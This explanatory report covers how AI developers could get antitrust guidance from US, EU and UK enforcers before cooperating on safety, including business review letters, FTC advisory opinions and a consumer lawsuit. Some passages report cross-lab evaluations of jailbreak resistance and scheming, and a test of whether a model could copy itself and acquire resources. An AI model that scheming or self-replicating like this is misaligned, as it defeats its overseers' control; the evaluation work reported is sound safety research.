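# Advance Antitrust Guidance for AI Safety Cooperation: Business Review Letters, Advisory Opinions and Enforcers' Statements

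## What is advance antitrust guidance, and why would AI companies want it?

Advance antitrust guidance is an answer that a competition authority gives a company before the company acts. The company describes an agreement it would like to make, usually with one or more rivals, and asks whether the authority would object. A competition authority, or enforcer, is a public body that enforces antitrust law, which protects rivalry between businesses and which Europeans call competition law. In the United States, the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both give such answers. The European Commission and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) have their own procedures. The Antitrust Division gives a company a statement of its "current enforcement intentions", according to the Department of Justice's *What Is A Business Review?*, and no answer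 from any of these authorities is a licence. Lawyers use the term "comfort letter" when an enforcer says that it does not plan to act but makes no binding decision that the conduct is lawful.

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have an unusual reason to seek advance guidance. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes them as being in a race where a laboratory that spends months on safety work loses ground to one that does not, so each has a motive to cut corners unless the others hold back too. The obvious remedy is an agreement among the developers, but an antitrust lawyer would warn them against making one.

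### What antitrust law restricts

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies whose object or effect is to restrict competition in the EU's internal market, and the Chapter I prohibition in the UK's Competition Act 1998 does much the same for trade within the UK. All three require some meeting of minds, so a developer that decides alone to hold back a model breaks none of them, even if its customers lose a great deal. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that US courts have refused to find a violation where rivals merely watch one another and act in parallel.

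Taken literally, Section 1 would catch almost any business contract, so US courts usually apply one of two tests. Under the per se rule, some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output, are illegal without proof of their effects, and good intentions are no defence. Felstead gives the example of laboratories that promise not to undercut one another so that each can keep paying for safety research. A court could condemn the promise as price fixing without asking what the research had achieved. Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, where the court weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The plaintiff has to prove harm, and the companies can justify the agreement. These cases are slow and expensive, but companies can often win them.

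The word "competition" in that second test matters for AI because safety alone does not count as a justification. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* states that any restraint needs procompetitive justifications strong enough to offset it. The US Supreme Court applied this idea to safety in 1978, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*. The society forbade its members to bid against one another on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because it amounted to arguing that competition is bad. Showing only that an agreement makes the world safer would therefore probably not be enough. A frontier developer would do well to show that it gives customers a better or more trustworthy product, or lets the companies build something they could not build separately.

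European law draws a comparable line between restrictions "by object", which an authority can condemn without proving effects, and restrictions "by effect". But it is more flexible, because under Article 101(3) even a serious restriction can in principle qualify for an exemption if it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and does not eliminate competition. UK law has an equivalent exemption.

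### Who can sue, and who has to judge

In the United States, the Justice Department and the FTC can both bring civil cases over agreements of this kind, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents or under their own states' antitrust laws. Private businesses and individuals file most US antitrust suits and can recover three times their losses.

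Private plaintiffs can sue without an enforcer's permission, and four consumers have already sued AI companies. On 18 September 2026 they brought a class action, *Buist v. Anthropic*, against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products and seek treble damages and an injunction. They claim the slowdown made their subscriptions worth less, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or minutes.

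Companies must normally rely on self-assessment, which means judging for themselves whether an agreement is lawful. They don't have to get it approved, and they have no right to approval if they want it. In the EU, companies used to notify their agreements to the European Commission and wait for an exemption, until a reform that took effect in 2004 abolished that system. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, points out that large incumbents can afford specialist lawyers and economists to help with self-assessment, while small and mid-sized firms cannot. Self-assessment also became harder in the United States after December 2024, when the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Advance guidance is a narrow exception that lets a company with a hard case ask the enforcer before it acts.

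### Five kinds of safety cooperation

How hard the case is depends on what the companies would agree to do, and above all on how much of their freedom to compete they would give up. The five kinds of cooperation below are ordered roughly from least to most risky, but the details of an agreement could move any of them up or down.

Sharing information about threats and incidents carries the least antitrust risk. By April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun exchanging information to detect "adversarial distillation", a technique for replicating the outputs of an advanced model. They did this through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. Exchanges of information raise antitrust concerns because rivals can use them to coordinate prices or plans. A description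 of an attack helps very little with that, unlike a customer list or a release date. Yet even with this low-risk form of cooperation, the companies were unsure what they could lawfully share. Distillation also threatens the developers' revenue as well as safety, and an enforcer would want to know which of the two an exchange was protecting.

Testing one another's models goes a step further, because each company lets a rival examine its product. The best-known case is the joint evaluation that OpenAI and Anthropic carried out in the summer of 2025. Each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models, and OpenAI (2025) published its results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies switched off some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The tests covered whether a model follows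 its developer's instructions when a user pushes against them, whether users can talk it out of its safety training, how often it invents facts, and whether it schemes. The findings were commercially awkward. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in the tests for invented facts, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers.

The exercise posed about as little antitrust risk as mutual testing can. The models had all been publicly released, OpenAI reached Anthropic's through a public interface, and both companies published what they found, so neither learned a rival's plans. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the exercise. That is possible, but it is a guess, and protecting trade secrets would explain the same choice. Testing a model before its release would be more useful for safety, since the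 developer could still change it. It would also be legally riskier, because the tester would see what a competitor was about to sell.

Common safety standards loosely bind the companies' future conduct. By 2023, Anthropic had worked with an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, on a test of whether a model could "survive and spread" by copying itself and acquiring resources without human help. If all the frontier developers agreed to run that test before every release and publish the result, that would be a common standard. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, counts coordination on standards and safety testing among the forms of cooperation that are often good for competition, and US courts generally apply the rule of reason to standard-setting. A standard could still harm competition if only the incumbents can afford to meet it, or if it works as a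 tacit agreement not to sell certain products.

In a joint refusal to serve dangerous users, companies agree to turn certain customers away. Suppose one developer catches a customer seeking help with a biological weapon, and the others agree to refuse that customer too. If the first company only passed on a warning and each of the others decided for itself, this would be information sharing. The agreement makes it a boycott, and boycotts between rivals are usually illegal per se. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* finds some relief in Supreme Court opinions that applied a more lenient test to certain professional bodies' rules. The developers could also argue that the Court has mostly reserved the per se rule for boycotts meant to hurt a competitor, and that this customer isn't a competitor. That argument is weaker if the excluded customer is another AI company.

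An agreed slowdown carries the greatest risk. Less development means fewer or later products, and an agreement between rivals to produce less is an output restriction, one of the classic per se offences. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls a coordinated pause perhaps the most valuable safety measure open to the industry and also the one most likely to raise antitrust concerns. Much depends on how the companies arrange it. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers stop work on a type of model whenever tests reveal a dangerous capability in it, and Felstead goes through their four versions of the scheme:

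- Each developer pauses of its own accord, under public pressure. There is no agreement, and so little antitrust risk.
- The developers sign a contract to pause. A court could well apply the per se rule.
- Each developer hires the same outside auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failed test, its own or a rival's. One company's failure would still hold back another's output, but the auditor's independence gives the companies an argument for the rule of reason.
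- A law or regulation requires the pause. Companies that comply with it do not violate antitrust law.

The alleged agreement in *Buist* would belong with the contract, if the plaintiffs can prove that there was an agreement at all.

### What Anthropic asked for in 2023

Anthropic asked for antitrust guidance before the talk of a slowdown began. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) to ask the public how to make AI systems accountable. Anthropic's *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) is mostly about evaluations, audits and a register of large training runs, but in it the company also asked regulators for "guidance on permissible AI industry safety coordination given current antitrust laws". Felstead dates the comment to 2024, but its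 file name is dated 6 June 2023, and comments were due by 12 June that year.

Anthropic raised the issue mildly, writing that "sensible coordination around consumer-friendly standards seems possible" and that it would welcome regulators' guidance. It wanted only an explanation of existing law, whereas by the autumn of 2026 AI companies were asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, as reported in Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Anthropic had also written to an agency that does not enforce antitrust law and could not have given the answer itself.

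Whether companies need such guidance is disputed. Felstead argues that uncertainty deters them even from cooperation that would survive in court, because the legal expense and reputational damage of an investigation may outweigh the benefits of cooperating. The opposing view is that existing principles are already enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from other kinds. This was one of two views that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put to its contributors in November. The evidence for deterrence is thin and comes largely from the companies, which would benefit from lenient rules whether or not the current ones deter them. Still, the uncertainty over distillation concerned a practice that hardly anyone objects to, which is some reason to take the companies' complaint seriously.

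Asking for guidance carries its own risk. Stan reports that the plaintiffs in *Buist* present the companies' open doubts about whether their conduct was lawful as proof that the companies knew it was coordination. A request to an enforcer is at least a more orderly way to raise such doubts, and it comes before the conduct.

Anthropic wanted guidance for a whole industry, but the main routes open to a company mostly produce an answer to one question or proposal at a time. The US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Business Review Procedure* sets the terms for business review letters, which the Division announced on 8 July 2026 it would start issuing again, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Return of the DOJ Antitrust Division’s Business Review Letters* (2026). As ProMarket observes, such a letter makes a case by the Department much less likely but doesn't rule one out. None of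 the four answers in the table binds a court or stops a private plaintiff from suing.

| Who answers | Form of the answer | Whom the answer binds |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department, through the head of its Antitrust Division or a delegate | Business review letter: whether the Division now intends to challenge the proposed conduct | Nobody. The Division remains free to sue later, and the letter applies only to companies that joined in the request |
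| US Federal Trade Commission, or its staff | Advisory opinion on proposed conduct | The FTC, if the Commission itself gave the opinion, the company disclosed all the facts and the FTC has not withdrawn it. A staff opinion does not bind the Commission |
| European Commission | Guidance letter on a new or unresolved question of EU competition law | Nobody. The Commission can look at the same agreement again, and national authorities can differ |
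| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Short-form opinion: a brief published view on a proposed agreement that raises a new question | Nobody. It is a view and not a formal decision |

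## How does a Justice Department business review letter work?

The Justice Department has no authority to give advisory opinions to private parties, but its Antitrust Division has been willing to review companies' plans for several decades. A federal regulation, 28 CFR 50.6, sets out the procedure. In its preamble, the Department traces the practice to the "railroad release", by which the Division agreed not to start criminal antitrust proceedings. The Division then extended the practice to mergers and eventually set out its terms in a statement, which it has revised several times. The indexes of past reviews listed on the Department's *Business Reviews* page begin in 1968.

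### From the request to the answer

A company first writes to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Antitrust Division. The Division considers only proposed conduct, which may be in domestic or foreign commerce. It is therefore probably too late for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to ask about their existing exchange of information on distillation, but they could ask about a plan to widen it. A letter covers only the companies that requested it, so if three developers obtained one and a fourth later joined their scheme, the letter would not cover the fourth.

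The companies must give the Division "full and true disclosure", including background information, complete copies of the contracts and a detailed account of any oral side agreements. The Division can ask for whatever else it wants, and the companies must promptly confirm in writing anything they tell it orally. It also makes its own inquiries if it thinks they are appropriate.

Joint ventures and exchanges of information are two of the most frequent subjects of requests, and for these the Department of Justice publishes a longer list of what to send. Companies don't have to follow the list, but they may get a faster answer if they do. Both categories matter for AI safety, since a shared testing laboratory could well be a joint venture and a scheme for reporting incidents would be an exchange of information. Developers proposing such a scheme would send, among other things:

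- a sample of all the information they meant to exchange, and an account of how specific and how recent it would be
- a description of the market, including how companies in it usually set their prices
- the names and competitive significance of the companies that would stay outside the scheme
- the ten largest customers, with an estimate of what each buys in a year
- any safeguards against one company's own data reaching its competitors
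- documents that discuss whether the exchange is legal under antitrust law, or how it would affect competition and prices.

For a joint venture, the list is more intrusive and includes each participant's business plans from the previous two years for any product the venture would also offer.

Many companies would hesitate to submit the documents about legality. The plaintiffs in *Buist* can cite only the companies' public doubts, and private doubts may well be franker. A company can withdraw its request at any time, but the Division may keep the documents and use them "for all governmental purposes", which presumably include investigating the company.

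The Division can refuse at the outset to consider a request. If it reviews the plan, it can say that it has no present intention to challenge the plan, that it intends to challenge it, or that it declines to take a view. It can also take any other position it considers appropriate. Companies can rely only on a letter signed by the Assistant Attorney General or a delegate, not on encouragement from a staff lawyer over the phone. If the plan also needs a regulator's approval, the Division normally expects the companies to obtain that first.

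A favourable letter leaves the Division free to sue later, but the regulation is more reassuring about criminal cases. It states that the Division "has never exercised its right to bring a criminal action" where it had said that it did not intend to act and the company had made full disclosure when requesting the letter. This describes past practice and leaves the right intact, but it still has some value to executives, who can go to prison for price fixing and similar offences. However, the Division is unlikely to approve a plan that it would consider criminal, so the AI companies contemplating an agreed slowdown, which have the most to fear from prosecution, are also the least likely to get the letter.

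The exchange then becomes public. When the Division tells the companies its decision, it places their request and its letter in a file that anyone, including a plaintiff's lawyer, may ask to see. It adds the supporting information within thirty days and keeps that information available for a year. Companies can ask it to withhold particular documents, but they must identify the exact passages, say how long they need to stay secret and show good cause, such as damage to their relations with customers or competitors. The Division makes the final decision. Statute, executive order or "the national interest" can also limit publication, which might help a developer whose papers describe how somebody tried to build a weapon with its model.

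### What answers companies have received

In January 2013, the Division approved a plan by a fuel services company and an aviation company to form a joint venture that would be the only provider of flight support services at a Connecticut airport. Enforcers usually worry about sole providers, but the Division had "no present intention" to challenge the venture, partly because it did not expect anticompetitive effects, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?*.

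Letters on technical standards are closer to what AI companies might ask for. Okuliar, speaking as a Deputy Assistant Attorney General in the Division, recalled that it sent a favourable letter in 2006 to the VMEbus International Trade Association, which sets standards for computer hardware. The association wanted to let companies disclose, before it adopted a standard, the most they would charge for patents essential to that standard. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers received a similar letter in 2007.

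The Division issued more than 150 letters between 1991 and 2021, by Morrison Foerster's count. Demand was highest in the earlier years. Companies made 16 requests in fiscal 1998 alone, according to the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 1998*, and only 33 in the ten years covered by the Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2010*. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2015–2024* continues the series to September 2024, when that fiscal year ended. Adding up the annual figures gives these totals:

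| Fiscal years | Requests made | Granted | Denied | Declined | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2007 | 88 | 64 | 3 | 1 | 31 |
| 2010–2019 | 33 | 15 | 0 | 7 | 12 |
| 2020–2024 | 11 | 9 | 1 | Not listed | 4 |

Outcomes can exceed requests in a given year because the Division often finishes reviews that began in an earlier year. "Denied" presumably means the Division said it would challenge the plan, and "declined" presumably means it said it would not take a view.

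Denials are very rare, but companies withdrew about a third of the requests that the Division closed in each of the two full decades, so the procedure is less favorable to companies than the denial rate suggests. A company that expects a bad answer has good reason to withdraw, because the regulation requires publication only once the Division has acted. Some companies may instead have lost patience. The Division had 29 requests pending at the end of fiscal 2001, and when it cleared most of its backlog in fiscal 2003, half of the 26 cases it closed were withdrawals.

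In the first of these decades, the Division refused to take a view in one of 99 closed cases, which fits Okuliar's description of such refusals as "fairly rare". In the 2010s it refused in seven of 34, including two in fiscal 2013. Fewer than half of the requests closed in that decade ended in approval, compared with almost two-thirds in the earlier one. After a refusal, a company has disclosed its plan to the Division and the public but knows no more about the Division's intentions than before.

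Sources disagree on how often the procedure has been used. Morrison Foerster counts nine letters in 2020, when companies wanted to cooperate over COVID-19, and Wolters Kluwer's *Seven U.S. business review letters in seven months* (2020) counted seven by July. The Department's own total for the fiscal year that ended that September is only four, but it may leave out letters issued under the Department's temporary pandemic procedure, of which there were four by July. Morrison Foerster also puts requests at fewer than five a year from 2009 to 2019, whereas the Department recorded nine in fiscal 2010 and five in fiscal 2019. By any of these counts, few companies used the procedure even when it was working.

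### How long an answer takes

The Department tries to answer requests about joint ventures or information exchanges within sixty to ninety days if they arrive with everything on its list. It calls these periods "targets, not deadlines" and describes the faster procedure as a pilot.

In practice companies have usually waited longer. Morrison Foerster says a reply generally takes three to six months, and White & Case put the usual wait before the pandemic at six months. Bloomberg Law's *Flurry of DOJ Business Review Letters Breaks Trend* found that answers under the ordinary procedure had taken between 79 and 346 days since 2015. Among the requests answered in 2020, the American Optometric Association's took 105 days and the Association of Independent Commercial Producers' took 146, both fairly typical for the ordinary procedure. The department spends much of the time on follow-up questions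 and research into how the plan would affect competition.

Delays like these would matter less for a permanent scheme for sharing incident reports, which could wait six months for an answer, than for two developers that wanted to test each other's next models before release. To get an answer in time, the developers would have to ask about a standing arrangement well before they had particular models in mind.

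### The dormant years and the revival

The programme had been inactive since the start of the Biden administration in January 2021, according to Morrison Foerster. The Department's figures support this, since it granted no letters in fiscal 2022, 2023 or 2024, but companies made only two requests in those years. The figures don't show why companies made so few. They may have expected no reply, or an unwelcome one from that administration. The regulation stayed in force throughout, and the Department was still updating its web page on business reviews in June 2023.

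Dina Kallay, a Deputy Assistant Attorney General responsible for international matters, policy and appeals, announced the revival on 8 July 2026 at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. According to Morrison Foerster, Kallay gave companies an "open invitation" to ask the Division about proposed conduct. The published version of the speech, *The Innovation Dance*, covers patents, technical standards and court injunctions but does not mention business review letters. However, that text is headed "as prepared for delivery", and the Hudson Institute's *America's Competitive Edge* (2026) advertised the event as a conversation with a moderator, so Kallay may well have made the offer in answer to a question. If so, companies have an invitation without published terms, and the old regulation is still the best guide to what the Division will want from them.

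As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Division had issued a letter on any subject since the revival, or that an AI company had requested one. This is inconclusive because the regulation does not require the Division to publish a request until it has acted on it. At its old pace, the Division would have taken until sometime between October and the following January to answer a request made in July. The Department's annual workload statistics don't cover this period because it published the final ones in 2024.

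That autumn, AI companies sought the broad exemption so that they could coordinate a slowdown. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argued that they already had more room for collective safety work than the debate over an exemption suggested. In November, the antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce were still discussing a letter on AI safety as a possibility. Most of them opposed an exemption but thought that guidance from the agencies would be useful, and one called a business review letter "well suited to the issue". Another wanted "prompt (!) responses" to requests, and the exclamation mark suggests that this expert had seen slow ones.

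### Who would answer a request now

The Division revived the programme when it was short of staff. Morrison Foerster warns that an answer may therefore take longer than the usual three to six months, and advises companies to judge the programme by the timing and quality of the first reply. Staff inexperience is also a problem. Law360's *'Experience Drain' Leaves FTC, DOJ Staffers More Hesitant* reports that the Division's then head, some months before leaving, said that job applicants no longer needed the substantial record it had once required. The head presented this as good news for young lawyers, but it may not help a company with an unusual request. Predicting how a new kind of agreement will affect competition takes judgement, and hesitant officials can ask for more documents or decline to take a view.

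The leadership has also changed repeatedly. Gail Slater left as Assistant Attorney General in February 2026, and Omeed Assefi then led the Division as acting head, Mondaq reported in May. Assefi said goodbye to colleagues on 26 June, according to an email described by Vasant (2026) in *Assefi departs US DOJ, thanks staff in farewell note*. At about the same time, Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward took direct control of the Division. Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers* reports that there was no formal announcement or consultation with the Senate. Kallay's invitation came less than two weeks after Assefi's farewell.

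The Division can still issue letters after these changes, because a delegate can sign them. But the changes make a letter harder to rely on, since companies cannot know who will be in charge a year into an agreement. How the Division reaches its decisions is also disputed. In April 2026, two Democratic senators asked the Department's acting inspector general to investigate whether officials had let corporate lobbyists interfere with antitrust enforcement (Warren and Klobuchar, 2026). They cited reports that senior officials had overruled antitrust experts to favour companies seeking approval for mergers. Woodward has since defended the role of political appointees. Law360's *DOJ Official Says Political Appointees Play Antitrust Role* quotes him as arguing that it would be "blatantly unconstitutional" for the Department's leaders merely to defer to unelected officials. The senators' concerns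 were about mergers, and nobody has shown that lobbying has affected a business review. But a letter on AI safety would be conspicuous and politically contentious, and the companies requesting it would be among the richest in the country. Approval might look like special treatment, which would make the letter easy for the next administration to withdraw.

On 5 August 2026, four weeks after the revival, the Division revoked a business review letter it had issued in 1987 to Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a firm that advises investors on how to vote their shares. ISS had told the Division that it would advise only on voting and corporate governance and would stay out of companies' operations. The Division now considers ISS's consulting business a breach of that condition. It also objects that ISS and its main rival, Glass Lewis, control more than 90% of the market, in an industry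 that barely existed in 1987.

On this account, ISS lost its letter because its business outgrew the plan the Division had approved, and other recipients can avoid that by keeping to their plans or asking again. But the Division also said that the letter no longer reflected its view of ISS's practices, and politics may have played a part. A&O Shearman's *DOJ Withdraws Longstanding Business Review Letter Issued to Institutional Shareholder Services* (2026) notes that a presidential order of December 2025 had told several federal agencies to investigate "politically-motivated" proxy advisers. It adds that the Division had raised concerns about competition in the industry as early as 2020, so the order cannot be the whole explanation. The firm advises companies with old letters to check whether their present business still matches what they told the Division. ISS took decades to outgrow its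 plan, but a frontier developer, whose products and customers change much faster, might have to make that check every few months.

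## How do FTC advisory opinions and staff letters differ?

A company can also ask the FTC for advice, but its protection from a lawsuit depends on whether the commissioners or their staff answer. The commissioners are a small group appointed by the president, and the agency's lawyers and economists work under them. If the commissioners approve a plan, the FTC commits not to sue the company over what it does in reliance on their advice, even if they later change their minds. A staff letter carries no such commitment. In *Informal Advisory Opinion Request and Response Files*, a notice about its records, the FTC calls commissioners' opinions "formal" and staff opinions "informal".

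*Unlocking the Federal Trade Commission's Advisory Opinions* (Parisi, 2025) traces the advisory opinion procedure to June 1962, when the FTC wanted to steer businesses away from illegal practices before it had to sue them.

### Who answers, and what they refuse

Four short sections of the FTC's *16 CFR Part 1* set the rules for requesting advice. Any person or company may ask about a course of action it proposes. The commissioners will answer "where practicable" if the request raises a substantial or novel question of fact or law that neither they nor a court has clearly settled, or if the subject and the publication of their advice on it are of significant public interest. Staff may answer where an opinion from the commissioners "would not be warranted". Parisi objects that the rules do not define "significant public interest", which gives the FTC wide discretion over which requests it accepts.

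A plan by frontier developers to test one another's unreleased models would seem to qualify on both grounds, so in principle it should go to the commissioners, but they rarely answer requests themselves. *Topic and Yearly Indices of Health Care Antitrust Advisory Opinions* (Albert, Monahan and Peay, 2025) lists the FTC's antitrust opinions on health care and marks those the Commission itself issued. The most recent Commission opinion, on a drug company's proposed settlement of a patent case, dates from May 2004, and staff wrote all the later opinions on the list.

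The FTC does not answer hypothetical questions and may ignore letters about unnamed companies. It would probably have refused Anthropic's 2023 request for guidance, which described no particular plan.

The FTC will also normally turn down a request if it or another government agency is investigating substantially the same conduct or has a proceeding about it. *Buist* should not count, since consumers brought it. But if the Justice Department opened an inquiry into the alleged slowdown, the FTC would probably turn down requests from developers with a similar plan.

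The last ground for refusal is that an informed answer would require extensive investigation or testing. This could be a problem for AI companies, because the benefits of a safety agreement may depend on technical claims, such as the claim that a test detects a dangerous capability. Parisi points out that the FTC cannot compel outsiders to supply information for an advisory opinion and that its staff seldom ask them to. The companies would therefore do well to submit evidence, preferably from an independent source, that a lawyer can assess without running the models.

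The application is simpler than the Justice Department's. The company writes to the Secretary of the FTC, states its question, cites the provision of law that raises it, names everyone involved and sets out all the facts it believes are material. The FTC has no standard requirement for business plans or documents about legality, though it can ask for more facts. But it publishes faster, putting the request and the answer on the public record as soon as the company has received the answer. A company that wants to keep something confidential must ask separately.

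### What happens if the FTC changes its mind

The commissioners can reconsider their advice at any time and rescind it "where the public interest requires". If they rescind it, they must notify the company so that it can stop the conduct. The FTC will not proceed against the company for acting on the advice in good faith if the company presented all the relevant facts fully and accurately and stops promptly when notified.

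If the commissioners approved a scheme for sharing incident reports and withdrew their approval three years later, the developers would have to end the scheme, but the FTC could not sue them over those three years. The Justice Department's regulation contains no equivalent promise about civil cases, so a Commission opinion offers better protection in this respect than a business review letter. However, the opinion restrains only the FTC and covers only the company that asked for it.

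For a staff letter, the rules provide only that the Commission may rescind the advice and, where appropriate, start an enforcement proceeding. They contain no provision on good-faith reliance. When staff wrote to Doylestown Health Physicians in 2021, the FTC attached a notice that the Commission had neither reviewed nor approved the letter. Commissioners sometimes disagree with their staff, and the FTC lists a decision in which they overruled a 1979 staff letter about gasohol, a blend of petrol and alcohol.

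A staff letter still has some value because it comes from the people who would investigate the company and recommend a case. They would be embarrassed to recommend one against a plan they had cleared on the same facts. But a company that wants a promise needs an advisory opinion from the commissioners.

### Who has asked

Parisi counted 134 published opinions on competition, of which 119 concerned health care. The other 15 date from 1984 to 2013 and cover industries as different as petroleum and online advertising. The latest is a staff letter to an association of money transmitters. The count leaves out the early years, because the FTC received many requests in 1962 but the oldest opinion on its website is from 1982.

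Health care probably dominates because the FTC made it easy for that industry to ask for advice. Albert and colleagues describe a division of about 40 lawyers and investigators who work only on health-care antitrust. In policy statements from the 1990s, the FTC also committed to answering health-care requests within 90 or 120 days of receiving all the information it needed, depending on the subject. It has made no such commitment to AI companies. Many of the health-care questions were also narrow, such as whether a non-profit hospital could sell discounted drugs to its retired employees.

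Even in health care, requests have nearly stopped. Albert and colleagues list only four opinions from the start of 2013 to December 2025, issued in 2013, 2014, 2017 and 2021. The last three address whether a plan for discounted drugs or devices fits an exemption for non-profit institutions. Only the 2013 letter deals with cooperation between competitors, and none of the four deals with AI.

There is no sign of an AI opinion elsewhere either. The FTC's *Advisory Opinions*, an online library that also covers consumer protection, listed 387 opinions in January 2026 and again in September, so the FTC probably published none in between. The library had listed 384 in June 2024. The three additions may include an opinion from 2025, but none can be a new antitrust opinion on health care, because Albert and colleagues would have listed it. The FTC publishes its answers immediately, so it is unlikely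 to have answered an AI company in secret, though a pending request would not be visible.

### The Norman letter

The 2013 letter went to the Norman Physician Hospital Organization (Norman PHO), which a physicians' association and a local hospital system had formed in Oklahoma in 1994. It had about 280 doctors in 38 specialties and four hospitals, according to Hall Render's *FTC Approves Norman PHO Clinical Integration Program* (2013). Until then it had used a "messenger model", in which an intermediary carries offers between insurers and individual doctors so that the doctors do not agree on prices. It now wanted to negotiate with insurers jointly on behalf of all its members.

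Independent doctors who set their prices together are normally fixing prices, which is illegal per se. Norman PHO argued that its doctors would no longer be working independently. Under its "clinical integration" plan, they would follow common treatment guidelines, share an electronic platform and commit to taking part. Norman PHO claimed that this would make care better and cheaper than separate practices could on their own.

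The staff accepted this. They found that the plan could produce "a high degree of interdependence and cooperation" among the doctors and "significant efficiencies", according to an article on JD Supra, a site that carries law firms' commentary. Joint contracting appeared to be "subordinate" to the effort to improve care, so the staff applied the rule of reason. They also noted that the plan involved no agreement between competing hospitals, because only one hospital system belonged to the network.

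The obvious danger was the network's size, since it included most of the doctors in and around Norman, as another article on JD Supra observes. But the plan was non-exclusive, so an insurer that disliked the network's terms could try to deal with its doctors separately. This would not have protected insurers if the doctors had refused in practice to deal outside the network.

On 13 February 2013 the staff concluded that they had "no present intention to recommend" that the Commission sue. FTC letters also set out when the agency may withdraw its advice. Parisi quotes a 2010 letter to another hospital that gives four grounds: substantial anticompetitive effects, use of the programme for improper purposes, a significant change in the facts, and the public interest more generally. A company with a favourable letter therefore has to monitor the results of its plan as well as keep to the plan's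 terms.

The Norman PHO letter was the fifth FTC letter on a network of this kind, and four of the five were favourable, according to Mondaq's *FTC Issues Another Favorable Clinical Integration Program Advisory Opinion*. The exception was a 2006 letter to Suburban Health Organization in Indiana, which wanted to be the exclusive bargaining agent with most insurers for 192 doctors employed at eight hospitals. According to the FTC, staff found that the plan would eliminate price competition among the hospitals for those doctors' services. Both groups promised better care, but the Indiana plan joined competing hospitals and meant that most insurers could contract for the doctors only through the group.

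JD Supra's *Just How Much Integration Is Enough* argues that the principles of the Norman letter apply equally to joint ventures outside health care. If so, a restriction on competition is more likely to survive antitrust review when it serves a joint project that is worthwhile in itself. Two AI developers might build a shared testing laboratory and agree not to release a model until the laboratory had finished testing it. They could compare that delay to Norman's joint contracting, although the FTC might well consider a delay in output more harmful. Developers who agreed only to delay release would have no joint project for the delay to serve.

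An answer the FTC gave in 1995 suggests how it would treat a plan of that sort. A body that accredited career schools had proposed to withdraw accreditation from schools whose tuition fees were too high or, more mildly, to make them justify their fees to students. Parisi recounts that the FTC rejected both proposals, citing the *Professional Engineers* case against the argument that unrestrained competition over tuition was "unwise or dangerous". It accepted a third proposal, to compile fee information that was already public and give it to students. By the same reasoning, AI companies would find it much easier to get approval to publish safety results together than to penalise a rival whose model fell short.

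The FTC took almost 21 months to issue the Norman letter. The group sent its request on 26 May 2011, with 36 pages of argument and 23 of exhibits, and supplied more documents six times before it received the 21-page answer. The FTC took just as long over a similar request from TriState Health Partners, which it received in July 2007 and answered in April 2009.

FTC staff can review simpler plans much faster. On 26 July 2010, lawyers for Rx-360, a consortium of drug manufacturers, asked whether its members could share safety audits of their common suppliers (Lewers and Blenkinsop, 2010, *Rx-360 Audit Programs*). Staff sent a favourable answer about seven weeks later, on 15 September. The FTC explained that members would share the results of earlier audits and the cost of new ones. Mutual testing of AI models has a similar purpose, but an AI developer would examine a competitor's product rather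 than a supplier's.

### Which agency would take an AI request

Either agency could handle a request from an AI company. The FTC (2026) told a Senate committee that its mandate to promote competition covers most sectors of the economy, and the Justice Department's covers AI companies too. The two agencies usually agree on which of them will handle a matter, largely based on which knows the industry better. The agency a company chooses to write to may therefore not be the one that handles its request.

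The choice should depend on which risk concerns the company most. An FTC opinion does not stop the Justice Department from bringing criminal charges, so a business review letter is more useful for any plan that comes near a per se offence. A company that has a lower-risk plan and is mainly concerned about a later change of policy would do better with an opinion from the commissioners, if it could get one. Applying to both agencies at once might fail, because the FTC could regard a pending business review as another agency's proceeding.

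### The FTC after *Trump v. Slaughter*

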